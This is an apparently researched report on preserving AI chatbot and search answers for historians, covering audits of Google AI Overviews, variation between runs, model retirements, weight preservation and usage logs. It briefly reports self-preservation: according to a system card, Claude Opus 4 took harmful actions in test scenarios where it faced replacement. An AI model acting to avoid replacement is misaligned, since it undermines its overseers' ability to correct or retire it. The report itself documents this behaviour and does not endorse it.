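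In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched Google for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua". The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said Paul had won. A search after the match may well have returned a different answer, and a copy of the Overview without its sources would not explain the mistake.

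### How much answers vary

Grossman and colleagues also measured how much an answer's sources change from one run to the next. They used SerpAPI, a commercial service that collects Google results automatically and can imitate a phone or computer in a chosen city. For each of 100 queries, they collected the results twice at the same moment for every combination of device (phone or desktop) and city (Newark, New Jersey, or Austin, Texas). They compared the lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources that appear on both lists divided by the number of different sources on the two lists combined. If two answers cite eight sources each and share six, they cite ten different sources in all, so the similarity is 0.6.

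| Difference between the two runs | AI Overviews | Gemini | Ordinary search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| City | 0.64 | – | 0.76 |
| Device | 0.55 | – | 0.69 |
| City and device | 0.55 | – | 0.67 |

For two lists of ten sources, 0.66 means they share about eight and 0.46 about six. The researchers reached Gemini through its API, which doesn't factor in city or device, so they just ran each query twice.

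The device made more difference than the city. But both cities are in the United States, so this provides little evidence about differences between countries. Those differences were large when AI Mode did not name the winner of the 2020 election.

Small changes in the wording of a query also mattered. The researchers took 200 queries and changed "what is" to "what's", shortened "United States" to "U.S.", added a question mark, or did the reverse. They compared the sources using a second measure, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list. For AI Overviews, similarity fell from 0.69 between two runs of an identical query to 0.49 after such an edit. For ordinary results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and Gemini's sources hardly changed.

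Two answers can cite different pages and still tell the reader the same thing. Overviews with similar sources tended to have similar wording, but comparing wording does not test meaning. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing meaning in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, three times each. For 27–40% of the questions, depending on the system, the three answers differed on whether they called any product the best. Shopping advice is a matter of opinion, so answers to factual questions about an election may vary less.

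The effect of the user's account is less clear. When Grossman and colleagues repeated the 100 queries from one author's signed-in Chrome profile, the AI Overviews' sources matched those collected through SerpAPI as closely as two SerpAPI collections matched each other. This suggests that archivists can learn a good deal about AI Overviews without an account. But the test covered only one person's profile, and chatbots that remember earlier conversations could vary more from user to user.

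### How an audit captures an AI Overview

An archive could largely copy the method in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers' program downloaded the trending searches from the American version of Google Trends, a public site where Google lists searches that are popular or rising quickly. The searches covered 19 subjects, from sports to politics. The program ran 55,393 searches in total, including repeats of those that trended for several days.

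For each search, the program opened Chrome with a new profile that had no cookies, stored pages or history, so earlier searches could not influence the results. It typed the query one character at a time with irregular pauses, because Google tries to detect automated searches. If Google showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, the program put the query back in the queue and tried again with another new browser, up to 20 times.

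Once the page had loaded, the program checked for an Overview by looking for the small icon beside the words "AI Overview". It did not rely on a fixed position in the page's code, because Google often changes that code. The program then clicked "Show more" to get the full text, because Google at first displays only the beginning of a long Overview.

The program copied the Overview's full text, the title and address of each source, and any passage in the source that Google's link pointed to. It also saved the addresses of the ordinary results on the first page. On average, about 30% of the websites an Overview cited did not appear among those results, so they could not have replaced the Overview's list of sources.

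Finally, the program visited the cited pages and extracted their main text. It kept whatever was visible on 262 pages with paywalls. It skipped YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and other social media, which often require a login and block automated access.

### What the audit found

Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the searches, or 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word such as "how", "who" or "is", and 9.5% for the rest. The overall rate also rose sharply on some days, reaching 32.1% on 2 April, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission around the Moon. An audit run only on that day would have produced an estimate more than twice as high.

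Searches about politics produced an Overview 7.5% of the time, and those about law and government 9.6%. Google has said it holds back Overviews on sensitive topics, and the researchers consider these low rates consistent with that policy. They also found that Google does not apply the policy evenly, since 26.6% of health searches got an Overview.

How often Google shows an AI Overview for political searches depends heavily on the form of the question. Grossman and colleagues asked Google what each member of Congress, and each runner-up from the last election, was known for, and got an Overview 93.8% of the time. A full question about a politician's career is very different from a name or a few words trending because of the day's news. An archive of how Google handles politics therefore needs several kinds of question about the same person or event.

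A recording project also needs to keep running searches about a news event after it is no longer new. In December 2025, Google showed AI Overviews for 4.8% of trending queries that had started trending in the previous five days and 12.7% of older ones.

When Overviews do appear on political subjects, a record needs to include their exact wording as well as their sources. Grossman and colleagues also submitted 1,000 debate questions, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed. A third of the resulting Overviews opened with a yes or a no, although some of these went on to present both sides.

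*Measuring Google AI Overviews* checked Google's AI answers against the pages they cited. It used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to divide the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages. The model classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention about 7% of all claims, contradicted just under 3%, and disagreed with each other about the remaining 1% or so. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

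An unsupported claim may still be true, and some of these claims probably had support that the program never collected. More than half of the claims that the sources omitted or contradicted were in Overviews that also cited social media, which the program had skipped. If the skipped pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Another problem was that the program often saved the cited pages hours or days after the Overview. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, more than half of the claims appeared unsupported, but the forecasts had changed by the time the pages were saved. Google may have reported the temperature correctly at the time. About 6% of political claims appeared unsupported, which was better than average, but a page of election results could also change before it was saved on the night of the count.

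All the searches came from Amazon's servers in Northern Virginia. The audit therefore describes what Google sent to new browsers in one American location that spring, and cannot show whether people in India or Brazil received the same answers. Trending searches also do not represent everything people ask Google, and just over half of those in the sample were about sports.

### Answers from an API and answers on the screen

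Many researchers collect chatbot answers through an API because it is much easier than automating a website. They can choose the model, keep its settings fixed and receive the answer as structured data, usually without meeting a CAPTCHA. But most people use a website or an app, where the company adds its own system prompt and decides which model to run and how to search the web. An API answer therefore records what a software developer could obtain, which may differ from what the public saw.

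Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the sources cited by chatbot websites with those cited through the companies' APIs. Their program put a shopping question to the ChatGPT or Gemini website, captured the answer, and sent the same question to the company's API, typically 0.17 seconds later. On average, the website and the API had only 12.0% of their cited domains in common for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. They had none in common in 61% of the ChatGPT pairs of answers and 43% of the Gemini pairs.

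Ordinary variation between runs accounts for part of the difference between website and API answers. Two runs of the same question on the ChatGPT website shared 26.0% of their domains, and two runs on the Gemini website shared 29.8%. The overlap between a website run and an API run was about half as large. The kinds of source also differed consistently. Gemini was 44 percentage points more likely to cite YouTube through the API than on its website, and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. A historian who had only the API answers would greatly overestimate how often Gemini referred shoppers to YouTube.

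The researchers could not determine what caused the differences, partly because they did not know which model the ChatGPT website was using. The site showed no model name to users who had not logged in. When asked, the chatbot named a model that the researchers were also using through the API, but they could not verify this. On Gemini's website, the displayed name matched the API model, but the sources still differed.

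Given these results, the similarity of 0.46 for Gemini in the earlier consistency test may not apply to the Gemini app, because Grossman and colleagues collected the answers through the API.

API answers are worth saving because they can include information that users never see. For each question, ChatGPT's API returned a list of the pages its search had found, about 37 on average, while the answer cited about three. A researcher could use this list to check whether the search had found a reliable page that the answer did not cite. The list does not show which pages influenced the answer's wording.

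### What each capture should contain

Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Robinson in *Who Will Save the Internet From Disappearing?* that the Internet Archive provides more than 500 affidavits a year to lawyers who want to use archived pages in court. Chris Freeland, a librarian at the Archive, said in the same interview that an archived page, unlike a screenshot, has an address that other people can check. Most chatbot answers have no public address, so whoever saves one has to record the circumstances in which the system produced it.

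| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, including punctuation, and any earlier turns in the conversation |
| Time | The date, time and time zone of the question and the answer |
| Place | The country and city of the internet connection, and the language setting |
| Device and service | Phone or computer; website, app or API |
| Account state | Logged in or out; type of subscription; any history or saved memories |
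| Model label | The name on the screen or in the API's response, or "not shown" |
| Answer | The full text after opening any hidden parts, with a screenshot and the page's code |
| Sources | Links in the text, links in a separate panel, and pages that the search found but the answer did not cite, each as its own list |
| Cited pages | A snapshot of each page, made as soon as the answer arrives |

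The separate lists of sources matter because some links are easier to see than others. An Overview shows three sources at first, and the user has to click for the rest. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an average of 5.8 linked pages in the text of an Overview and 7.2 in the panel beside it. A researcher who saved only the links in the text could therefore get a different count for the same answer than one who saved only those in the panel.

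For the chatbot websites, they saved the page as it appeared, screenshots, and the data sent between the server and the browser. That data included the full addresses of the pages Gemini cited and details of the searches behind an answer. Browser-based archiving tools such as Browsertrix already save this kind of traffic.

An archive should also record attempts that produced no answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recovered an AI Overview from only 134 of their 351 Google searches. In the other cases, Google may have shown no Overview, or the program may have failed to read it. The researchers made a similar distinction when recording sources, entering a zero when an answer displayed none and marking the information as missing when they could not read it. An archive could use different codes for a refusal, a CAPTCHA, a blank page and a search without an Overview. Someone studying the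 absence of AI Mode answers about the 2020 election would need to know that the system had declined to answer, not that the archive's program had failed.

### How many times to ask

If an answer appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a chatbot gives a false voting date in 5% of its answers. An archive that asks the question once has a 0.95 chance of missing the error, and one that asks twice has a 0.95 × 0.95 chance. It would need to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of recording the false date, or 299 times if the error appeared in 1% of answers. Asking five times would catch the more common error only 23% of the time and the rarer one about 5% of the time.

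By the same calculation, if all 59 runs in an archive gave the right date, the error rate was probably below 5%. But at a million answers a day, even a 1% error rate would mean that 10,000 people got the wrong date each day.

Recording an error once is also easier than measuring how common it is. If three of the 59 answers contained the false date, the best estimate of the error rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 14%.

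The formula assumes that each run is independent. Requests sent a few seconds apart may not be, because the system might reuse a stored answer or draw on the same search results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues left about two hours between repetitions, changed the order of the questions each time and used a fresh browser for the chatbots. They were still finding new sources on the third attempt, and the average number of domains ChatGPT had cited for a question rose from 2.65 after one request to 5.56 after three.

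The runs also have to take place under the same conditions. An archive that wants 59 runs on each type of device, phones and computers, in each of five countries needs 590 runs for each question. It cannot safely reach that number by combining answers from several weeks, because the company may have changed the system in the meantime.

To record short-lived faults, the timing of queries matters more than their total number. AI Mode refused to name the winner of the 2020 US presidential election for at least nineteen hours. An archive that queried it once a day, at a random time, would have had a 79% chance of doing so during those hours. An archive that queried it every twelve hours would have been certain to, but it would also have needed an American internet connection.

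No archive can repeat every question hundreds of times, and for many purposes it doesn't need to. To estimate how often a chatbot refuses election questions, asking many different questions once each is better than repeating a single question. Asking the same question many times makes sense for a few questions with serious consequences, such as when and where to vote. An archive could also start by asking each question five times, then ask it again if the answers disagree.

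### The Internet Archive's Ask Me Twice project

In 2025, Gold described the Internet Archive's daily news prompts as an experiment. By July 2026 they had become a project called Ask Me Twice, which Graham (2026) describes in *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)*. The project asks many chatbots around the world a growing range of questions on a frequent schedule, with several questions in a row in some sessions, and stores the prompts and answers in the Wayback Machine.

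Asking follow-up questions is useful when recording a chatbot's answers, because each reply depends on the conversation before it. A chatbot may give a careful summary when first asked about a candidate, then make a recommendation by the third question. Repeating the same questions on a regular schedule would also help researchers date changes in the system, as repeated snapshots do for a web page.

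The project is meant for researchers, journalists and policymakers, among others. The Internet Archive lists it with its other public projects on the Wayback Machine Labs site. The Archive also holds conversations between real users and chatbots. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes these conversations, which users had shared, perhaps without realising that an archive might save them.

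In July, Graham called Ask Me Twice a work in progress and invited others to help. He did not say how many questions, chatbots or countries the project includes, or how often it repeats each question. Without these details, historians cannot calculate how common an answer was, or tell whether a missing answer means that nobody asked the question.

The choice of questions will also shape the collection. Questions based on the day's news are a sensible priority, but Google tends to show fewer AI Overviews for new topics than for older ones. A fixed set of questions about voting rules, candidates and past election results, repeated throughout the year, would make it easier to compare answers from one month to the next.

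### What it would cost to store the answers

Storage is unlikely to limit such a project. If an archive put 1,000 questions a day to each of ten systems and repeated each question five times, it would collect 50,000 answers a day, or 18.25 million a year. Assuming each capture takes up two megabytes, to allow for the text, a screenshot and the page's code, a year of answers would need 36.5 terabytes. According to Gold, the Internet Archive takes in close to 150 terabytes of web pages a day, or that much in about six hours.

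Saving snapshots of the cited pages would raise the total to about 330 terabytes a year, or a little over two days' intake, assuming eight sources per answer (the average for AI Overviews) and two megabytes per page. The real figure could be lower because many answers would cite the same pages.

More repetition raises the cost of storage, but the number of requests it requires is a bigger problem. The following figures cover only the answers, not the pages they cite.

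| Repetitions per question | Answers per year | Storage per year | Equivalent intake of the Internet Archive | Average time between requests to each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.25 million | 36.5 terabytes | 6 hours | 17 seconds |
| 59 | 215 million | 431 terabytes | 3 days | 1.5 seconds |
| 299 | 1.09 billion | 2,183 terabytes | 15 days | 0.3 seconds |

A chatbot company would probably notice a program that asked a question every second and a half, all day, and might block it. Even small audits have trouble collecting answers from the public websites. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected 2,528 real requests for purchase advice but tested only a small subset for this reason.

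*Measuring Google AI Overviews* required a lot of engineering work to record just 40 days of one product. It proposes that companies offer APIs designed for audits, or agree to share data with independent researchers. An audit API would have to return the answer the public would get on the website, with its sources and layout. It would also need outside checks, because a company could give auditors better answers than it gives everyone else. Researchers could test for this by continuing to collect a smaller sample from the public website and comparing the two.

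## Will the AI systems behind those answers be available for study?

Researchers will probably be able to rerun many open-weight models of the 2020s, which anyone can download and store, but not the complete search engines and chatbots that most people used. Companies often withdraw a model within two years, and they rarely publish or preserve the other parts of the service that affected its answers. A recorded answer shows what a system told somebody, but to find out why, researchers would need to change one part of the system and ask again.

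### What produces an answer

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how likely each possible next word is. When somebody asks a chatbot about the news, the service typically puts the system prompt before the question. It may then query a search index, a store of web pages arranged for fast lookup. Ranking rules determine which pages come first, and the service adds passages from the top pages to the model's input.

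The model then writes the answer. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. Safety filters, which are often smaller separate models, can block the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

Suppose a voter asked a chatbot at 11 p.m. on 3 November 2026 who was ahead in a Senate race. The model's training had ended months earlier, so its weights held nothing about the count, and the answer came from a news page updated minutes before. If a historian runs the same weights in 2040 without a search engine, the model can only guess or decline to answer. With a 2040 search engine, it will probably give the certified result, which nobody knew that night.

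Preserved model weights would be much more useful with the complete inputs. For example, one AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a fight that had not yet happened, citing a satirical Facebook post. If Google kept the weights and all the inputs, a researcher could remove the post, run the model again and see whether the error disappeared. The weights and inputs still might not explain why AI Mode would not name the winner of the 2020 election, because the fault may have been in the separate step that checks election answers.

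A rerun may not match the original answer even when every part of the system is in place. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) repeatedly asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in sets of instructions. Only 28% of the 127 combinations of model and instructions produced the same items every time. A historian would have to run an old system many times and check whether the recorded answer fell within the usual range of its answers.

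### When companies retire models

Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company retired eight models in 2026, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 14 months after its release. It has retired every Claude model available during the US presidential election of November 2024.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. GPT-4o wrote the summaries in the opinion experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Shu and colleagues. Other researchers can reuse those summaries, but after the GPT-4o shutdown they will not be able to generate new ones with that model through the standard API.

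Retirements already affect a large part of the research literature on language technology. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these relied on at least one version that its developer had withdrawn or marked for withdrawal, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had already been withdrawn. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been withdrawn. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so later readers often cannot tell which one the researchers tested.

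The pattern is similar in medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models, and 41.6% were of models with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the citing paper's publication. A third of the 172 papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

The product that the public used can disappear long before the model does. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email copied to its developer forum, gave 23 July as the shutdown date for the version built for web search. In the autumn, researchers could still query GPT-4o, but not in the form that ChatGPT's users had used.

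AI companies also remove settings. In October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the newest version of its API, which now returns an error if a request includes them. Governments can also cut off access. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model, which is available again.

### Keeping a model and letting people use it

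In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This protects the weights from irreversible loss, but it gives outsiders no right to use them and does not cover the search results that shaped particular answers.

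Anthropic hopes to make past models available again, but says the cost of public access rises roughly in line with the number of models it runs. It has made an exception for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company still lets paying users chat with the model and others apply to use it through the API. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally, but has not committed to doing the same for other models.

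OpenAI gives customers more notice than Anthropic does. Its retirement policy contains no promise to keep weights, though the company may keep them anyway.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum notice | 60 days for publicly released models | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews |
| Promise to keep weights | Yes, for at least the company's lifetime | None in its retirement policy |
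| Use after retirement | Claude Opus 3 only, for paying users and approved API users | Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through the sales team |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that there was much more to do on access. Google does not appear to have made a similar promise about the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode.

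Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and stores the transcript with the company's analysis of how the model was deployed. Historians will probably find the analysis more useful, because a model can make up an account of its past.

### The public record of a system's behaviour

Researchers can still consult what a developer published about a system that is no longer running. A system card, which the developer usually publishes at launch, reports a model's abilities, risks and test results. According to Anthropic, the Claude 4 card describes invented scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement by another model. Claude Opus 4 usually argued for its survival by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the testers left it no other option. Outsiders can no longer repeat the test on that model, but the card is still evidence of what Anthropic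 knew at launch.

Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents are evidence of a company's intentions. A historian could compare a rule about political neutrality, for example, with recorded answers from the same month.

Release notes help researchers date changes in a product. OpenAI announced in its ChatGPT release notes that it would remove GPT-4.5 on 27 June 2026 and o3 on 26 August. A researcher who finds a ChatGPT answer labelled "o3" and dated September 2026 therefore has reason to doubt the label or the date.

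System prompts can be more revealing because they contain the operator's actual instructions, but few companies publish them. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that xAI and Anthropic were among the only major companies found to have done so by May 2025.

### What changed in Grok's prompt

xAI published its prompts after the episode of May 2025 in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on 14 May. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

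Grok's replies on X were timestamped public posts, so an investigator can compare those from before and after the change. If the off-topic claims started only after the prompt change and stopped once xAI reversed it, the prompt is a far better explanation than chance or a run of unusual questions. xAI gave the time in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May, so the change happened at 10:15 UTC if xAI meant local time, or at 11:15 UTC if it meant standard time.

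The published record does not show who made the change or why. Neowin reports that xAI did not name the person, who had bypassed its review process. The company does not appear to have released the inserted words either. Grok gave users its own version of its instructions, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often make such things up. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. Two episodes in about three months suggest that xAI had poor control over the prompt.

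xAI now posts Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code that keeps earlier versions with their dates. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company later reversed other prompt changes after Grok had given racist responses. An investigator can compare the published versions to see which sentences xAI added or removed, then look for a matching change in Grok's replies. Anyone with access to the same model could also test the two versions side by side. But outsiders cannot confirm that the live service used the published text, and an unauthorised change might never reach GitHub.

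### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

A researcher who has an open-weight model and the software to run it can change one sentence of the prompt while keeping everything else fixed. Archives can keep these models whole, so *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project that builds collections of AI-generated English and Czech for linguists, generally leaves them for later and concentrates on sampling closed models while they are still running. The project was too late to sample the original GPT-3 of 2020, which the researchers describe as "probably lost forever", though OpenAI may still have a private copy.

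Open models can disappear too if nobody stores them properly. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) assessed models for satellite images and other geographic data. Almost all were on GitHub, where an owner can delete them, but only 1.6% were in a permanent archive with a DOI, a lasting identifier for a digital object. Sarkar ran the eight open models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. People with the weights could still run those four, but they could no longer repeat the study as Sarkar had specified it.

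The Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, argues that saving the weights of publicly released models is much simpler than saving the whole web. The storage needed is modest. The largest model in Sarkar's study has 675 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 1.35 terabytes. A hundred models of that size would need 135 terabytes, less than the Internet Archive collects in web pages each day. Running one is harder because the computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory. That would take at least 17 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, unless the researcher compressed the model, which might change its answers.

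An open model is direct evidence about any service that used it. It can also help researchers test how AI answers work in general, such as whether models tend to repeat a false claim from a satirical page, but it cannot show how often Google's own model did so.

Even closely related models can behave differently. Sarkar gave the same 18 sets of instructions to two open models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Repeated answers from the smaller model had an average overlap of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the larger one. A historian who used one model as a substitute for the other would badly misjudge how consistent the original's answers were.

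Dong and colleagues recommend that researchers plan for a closed model's retirement when they publish. Researchers can release the model's raw answers, name an open substitute and report how it performs, or state that exact replication will be impossible. For election information, researchers could ask the closed model and its substitute the same thousand questions while the closed model is still running. Later readers would then know on which subjects the substitute's answers differed too much to stand in for the original's.

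### First steps by libraries and archives

So far, libraries have mostly discussed the problem. Candela, Dobreva and colleagues (2025), in *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage*, describe existing work on preserving AI as "modest". They argue that an archive needs to consider a model's training data and software dependencies, as well as the model itself. They leave open whether a description of the training data could replace the data itself, how much an archive should keep, and what the environmental impact would be. They propose to develop a method using collections from institutions such as the National Library of Scotland.

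In an article summarised in *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025), Thomas Padilla warned that future scholars might be unable to understand how AI shaped society. The Digital Preservation Coalition has raised the idea of preserving AI systems, but conceded that their size and complexity might make it "a flight of fancy".

The most concrete plan is the Gen AI Archive, a project in St. Gallen, Switzerland, led by the computer scientist Damian Borth. In May 2026, the newly formed foundation Internet Archive Switzerland announced that it would begin archiving AI models with the University of St. Gallen. *Internet Archive Switzerland* (2026) calls this an "emerging frontier for preservation". According to heise online's *Humanity's Memory*, the project aims to keep both the models and their output. The project does not appear to have published a list of what it holds. Without companies' cooperation,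 it can store open-weight models but only the output of closed ones.

*Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*, a presentation on the Association of Canadian Archivists' website, urges companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta to help archivists preserve their interfaces and the systems behind them.

### Objections, escrow and delayed access

Companies have good reasons not to hand over their weights or ranking rules. A thief could remove a model's safeguards and use it to plan attacks, and each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target. A rival could also use the weights without paying for the expensive training. Spammers could use ranking rules to push their pages up the search results.

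Researchers may not need a copy of a model's weights. Structured access lets them send questions to the model on its holder's computers and receive only the answers. Dong and colleagues note that safety filters can block legitimate work in fields such as biology, and that mostly big corporations have access to unfiltered models. Historians of news and elections would usually want the filters left on, because the filters helped determine what the public saw. Their requests are therefore less risky than those of researchers who need an unrestricted model.

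Structured access would also cost less than a public service. Anthropic's estimate that costs rise with each model applies to models that customers can use at any time, but a library or company could run an old model for only a few weeks a year. Somebody would still have to keep the model's software working on newer machines.

Escrow could preserve a model if its developer fails. The company deposits a copy with an independent institution, under a contract that states when the institution may open it, such as on a fixed date or if the company closes. Businesses already use this arrangement for software they depend on. A ten-year delay would also partly address the objection about trade secrets, because a model loses most of its commercial value once better ones replace it.

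Deposits can stay closed for too long, however. Internet Archive Switzerland's *Endangered Archives* (2026) rejects "dark archives", collections that nobody can consult, because "history should not be hidden". It concerns endangered collections, not AI models, but the objection also applies to an escrow contract without an opening date. The institution holding the deposit also has to last, so a national library would be a safer choice than a start-up. Trevor Owens, a specialist in digital preservation, says in Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Trevor Owens* that the technical problems of long-term storage are largely solved and that institutional commitment is harder to secure.

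A deposit useful for studying public information would need dated system prompts, the filters, the software and a sample of complete inputs, including the search results given to the model. The inputs would contain some users' private questions, so the company would have to remove personal details or use test questions instead. No major developer appears to have made such a deposit.

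## Who keeps records of what people asked AI and what they saw?

AI companies have the fullest records of what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply, but they delete many conversations and publish little beyond statistics. Researchers outside the companies have smaller collections, from users who agreed to share their conversations, posted them publicly or let a program record their browsing.

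Researchers' own prompts can't show what the public asked, because the researchers choose the questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), for example, tested six chatbots with factual questions about emerging headlines, typically within 24 hours of publication. Such a test measures how accurately chatbots answer questions about the news, but it can't show how many people asked about a story, how they worded their questions, or whether they began with a false rumour they had heard.

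### What the companies publish

A chatbot company's logs contain prompts and answers, usually with the time and the account. Over a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, so no outside collection is nearly as large as its logs. The logs are incomplete, however, because OpenAI normally removes a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it.

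OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, written with the Harvard economist David Deming, came out in September 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. It covered 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to aivancity, a French business school. Software labelled the conversations by purpose so that no researcher had to read them. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that 28.3% were requests for guidance, 28.1% involved writing and 21.3% were requests for information.

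The study had no category for news or politics. A question about an election result and a search for a recipe would both count as seeking information. The 21.3% is therefore at best a loose upper limit on how often people looked up news. People may also discuss politics when they ask for advice or help with writing.

OpenAI now regularly publishes figures based on users' messages. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, but not accounts run by employers and universities. OpenAI says that software removes personal details before other programs classify the messages.

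This protects users, but it also means that outsiders cannot check whether the software labelled a conversation correctly or sort the messages into new categories. A historian in 2050 will not be able to find out how many people asked about voting by post in October 2026 if OpenAI neither counted those questions nor kept the messages. Google does not appear to publish a comparable breakdown of the questions that lead people to AI Overviews.

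### How often people ask about news and politics

In December 2024, Anthropic published an estimate that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use, rising to just over 1% shortly before that year's US presidential election.

Surveys give much higher figures. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 people about the British general election of July 2024. In a 2025 paper, it reported that as many as 32% of chatbot users, and 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot in the week before the election to find information relevant to their vote. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that about one in ten US adults get news from chatbots. Roughly half of them said they came across news there that they thought was inaccurate.

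The estimates from logs and surveys can both be right because the logs count conversations and the surveys count people. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and 32 of those people ask about an election in one conversation. Then 32% of users have asked about the election, but only 3.2% of conversations are about it. Survey answers also depend on what people remember and what they consider political. Company logs don't depend on memory, but researchers cannot use them to work out how many voters never used a chatbot.

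*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several collections of chatbot conversations, is the most useful independent source on what people do in political conversations with chatbots. Looking for information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. The subjects included courts, taxes, war and state services as well as parties and ideology. Under a narrower definition that left out the most administrative material, information seeking and writing still accounted for 88.3% of messages, and self-expression for only 11.6%.

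These percentages are shares of political messages, so they do not show how common political messages are among all conversations. They suggest that if an archive saved only conversations about candidates, it would miss much of the political use of AI, such as when someone learns about government by asking a chatbot for help with a benefits form.

### Conversations that users agree to share

Researchers created WildChat, one of the largest open collections of chatbot conversations, by offering people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. The first full version contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers replaced users' IP addresses with codes but kept each user's country, so others can compare what people in different places asked.

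WildChat includes both questions and answers, and anyone can download and reanalyse it. But its users are not typical. They used a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and didn't need an account. This may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits anonymously, while others may have avoided subjects they would have raised in private. The models also ran without ChatGPT's own interface and web search, so WildChat is weak evidence of what ChatGPT told people about the day's news.

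With data donation, people hand over records of their ordinary chatbot use. A participant downloads a copy of their ChatGPT history, which may cover several years, removes anything they want to keep private and sends the rest to the researchers. EU law supports this method by giving people a right to copies of their personal data. Researchers can also survey participants to compare what a chatbot said about a party with how the person later voted. Few people are willing to donate their records, though, and those who are may have less to hide. Any conversations they deleted earlier are also missing.

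Browser panels record what happens on participants' screens, including AI Overviews that they never asked for and might not remember. Agarwal and Sen's extension logged whether an Overview appeared and what people clicked. A panel can therefore provide better evidence of what people saw than a chat history. But a browser extension on a computer does not record what the same person asks in a phone app, and people who know they are being recorded may search differently.

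| Source | Example and size | Who is included | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | OpenAI, with over a billion weekly users | Nearly everyone who uses the product | Deleted conversations are missing |
| Company usage reports | OpenAI's 2025 study, with 1.5 million conversations | People with personal accounts | The company chooses the categories and what to publish |
| Datasets collected with consent | WildChat, with one million conversations in its first full version | People who accepted free access in return for publication | Many technically minded users, and fewer private subjects |
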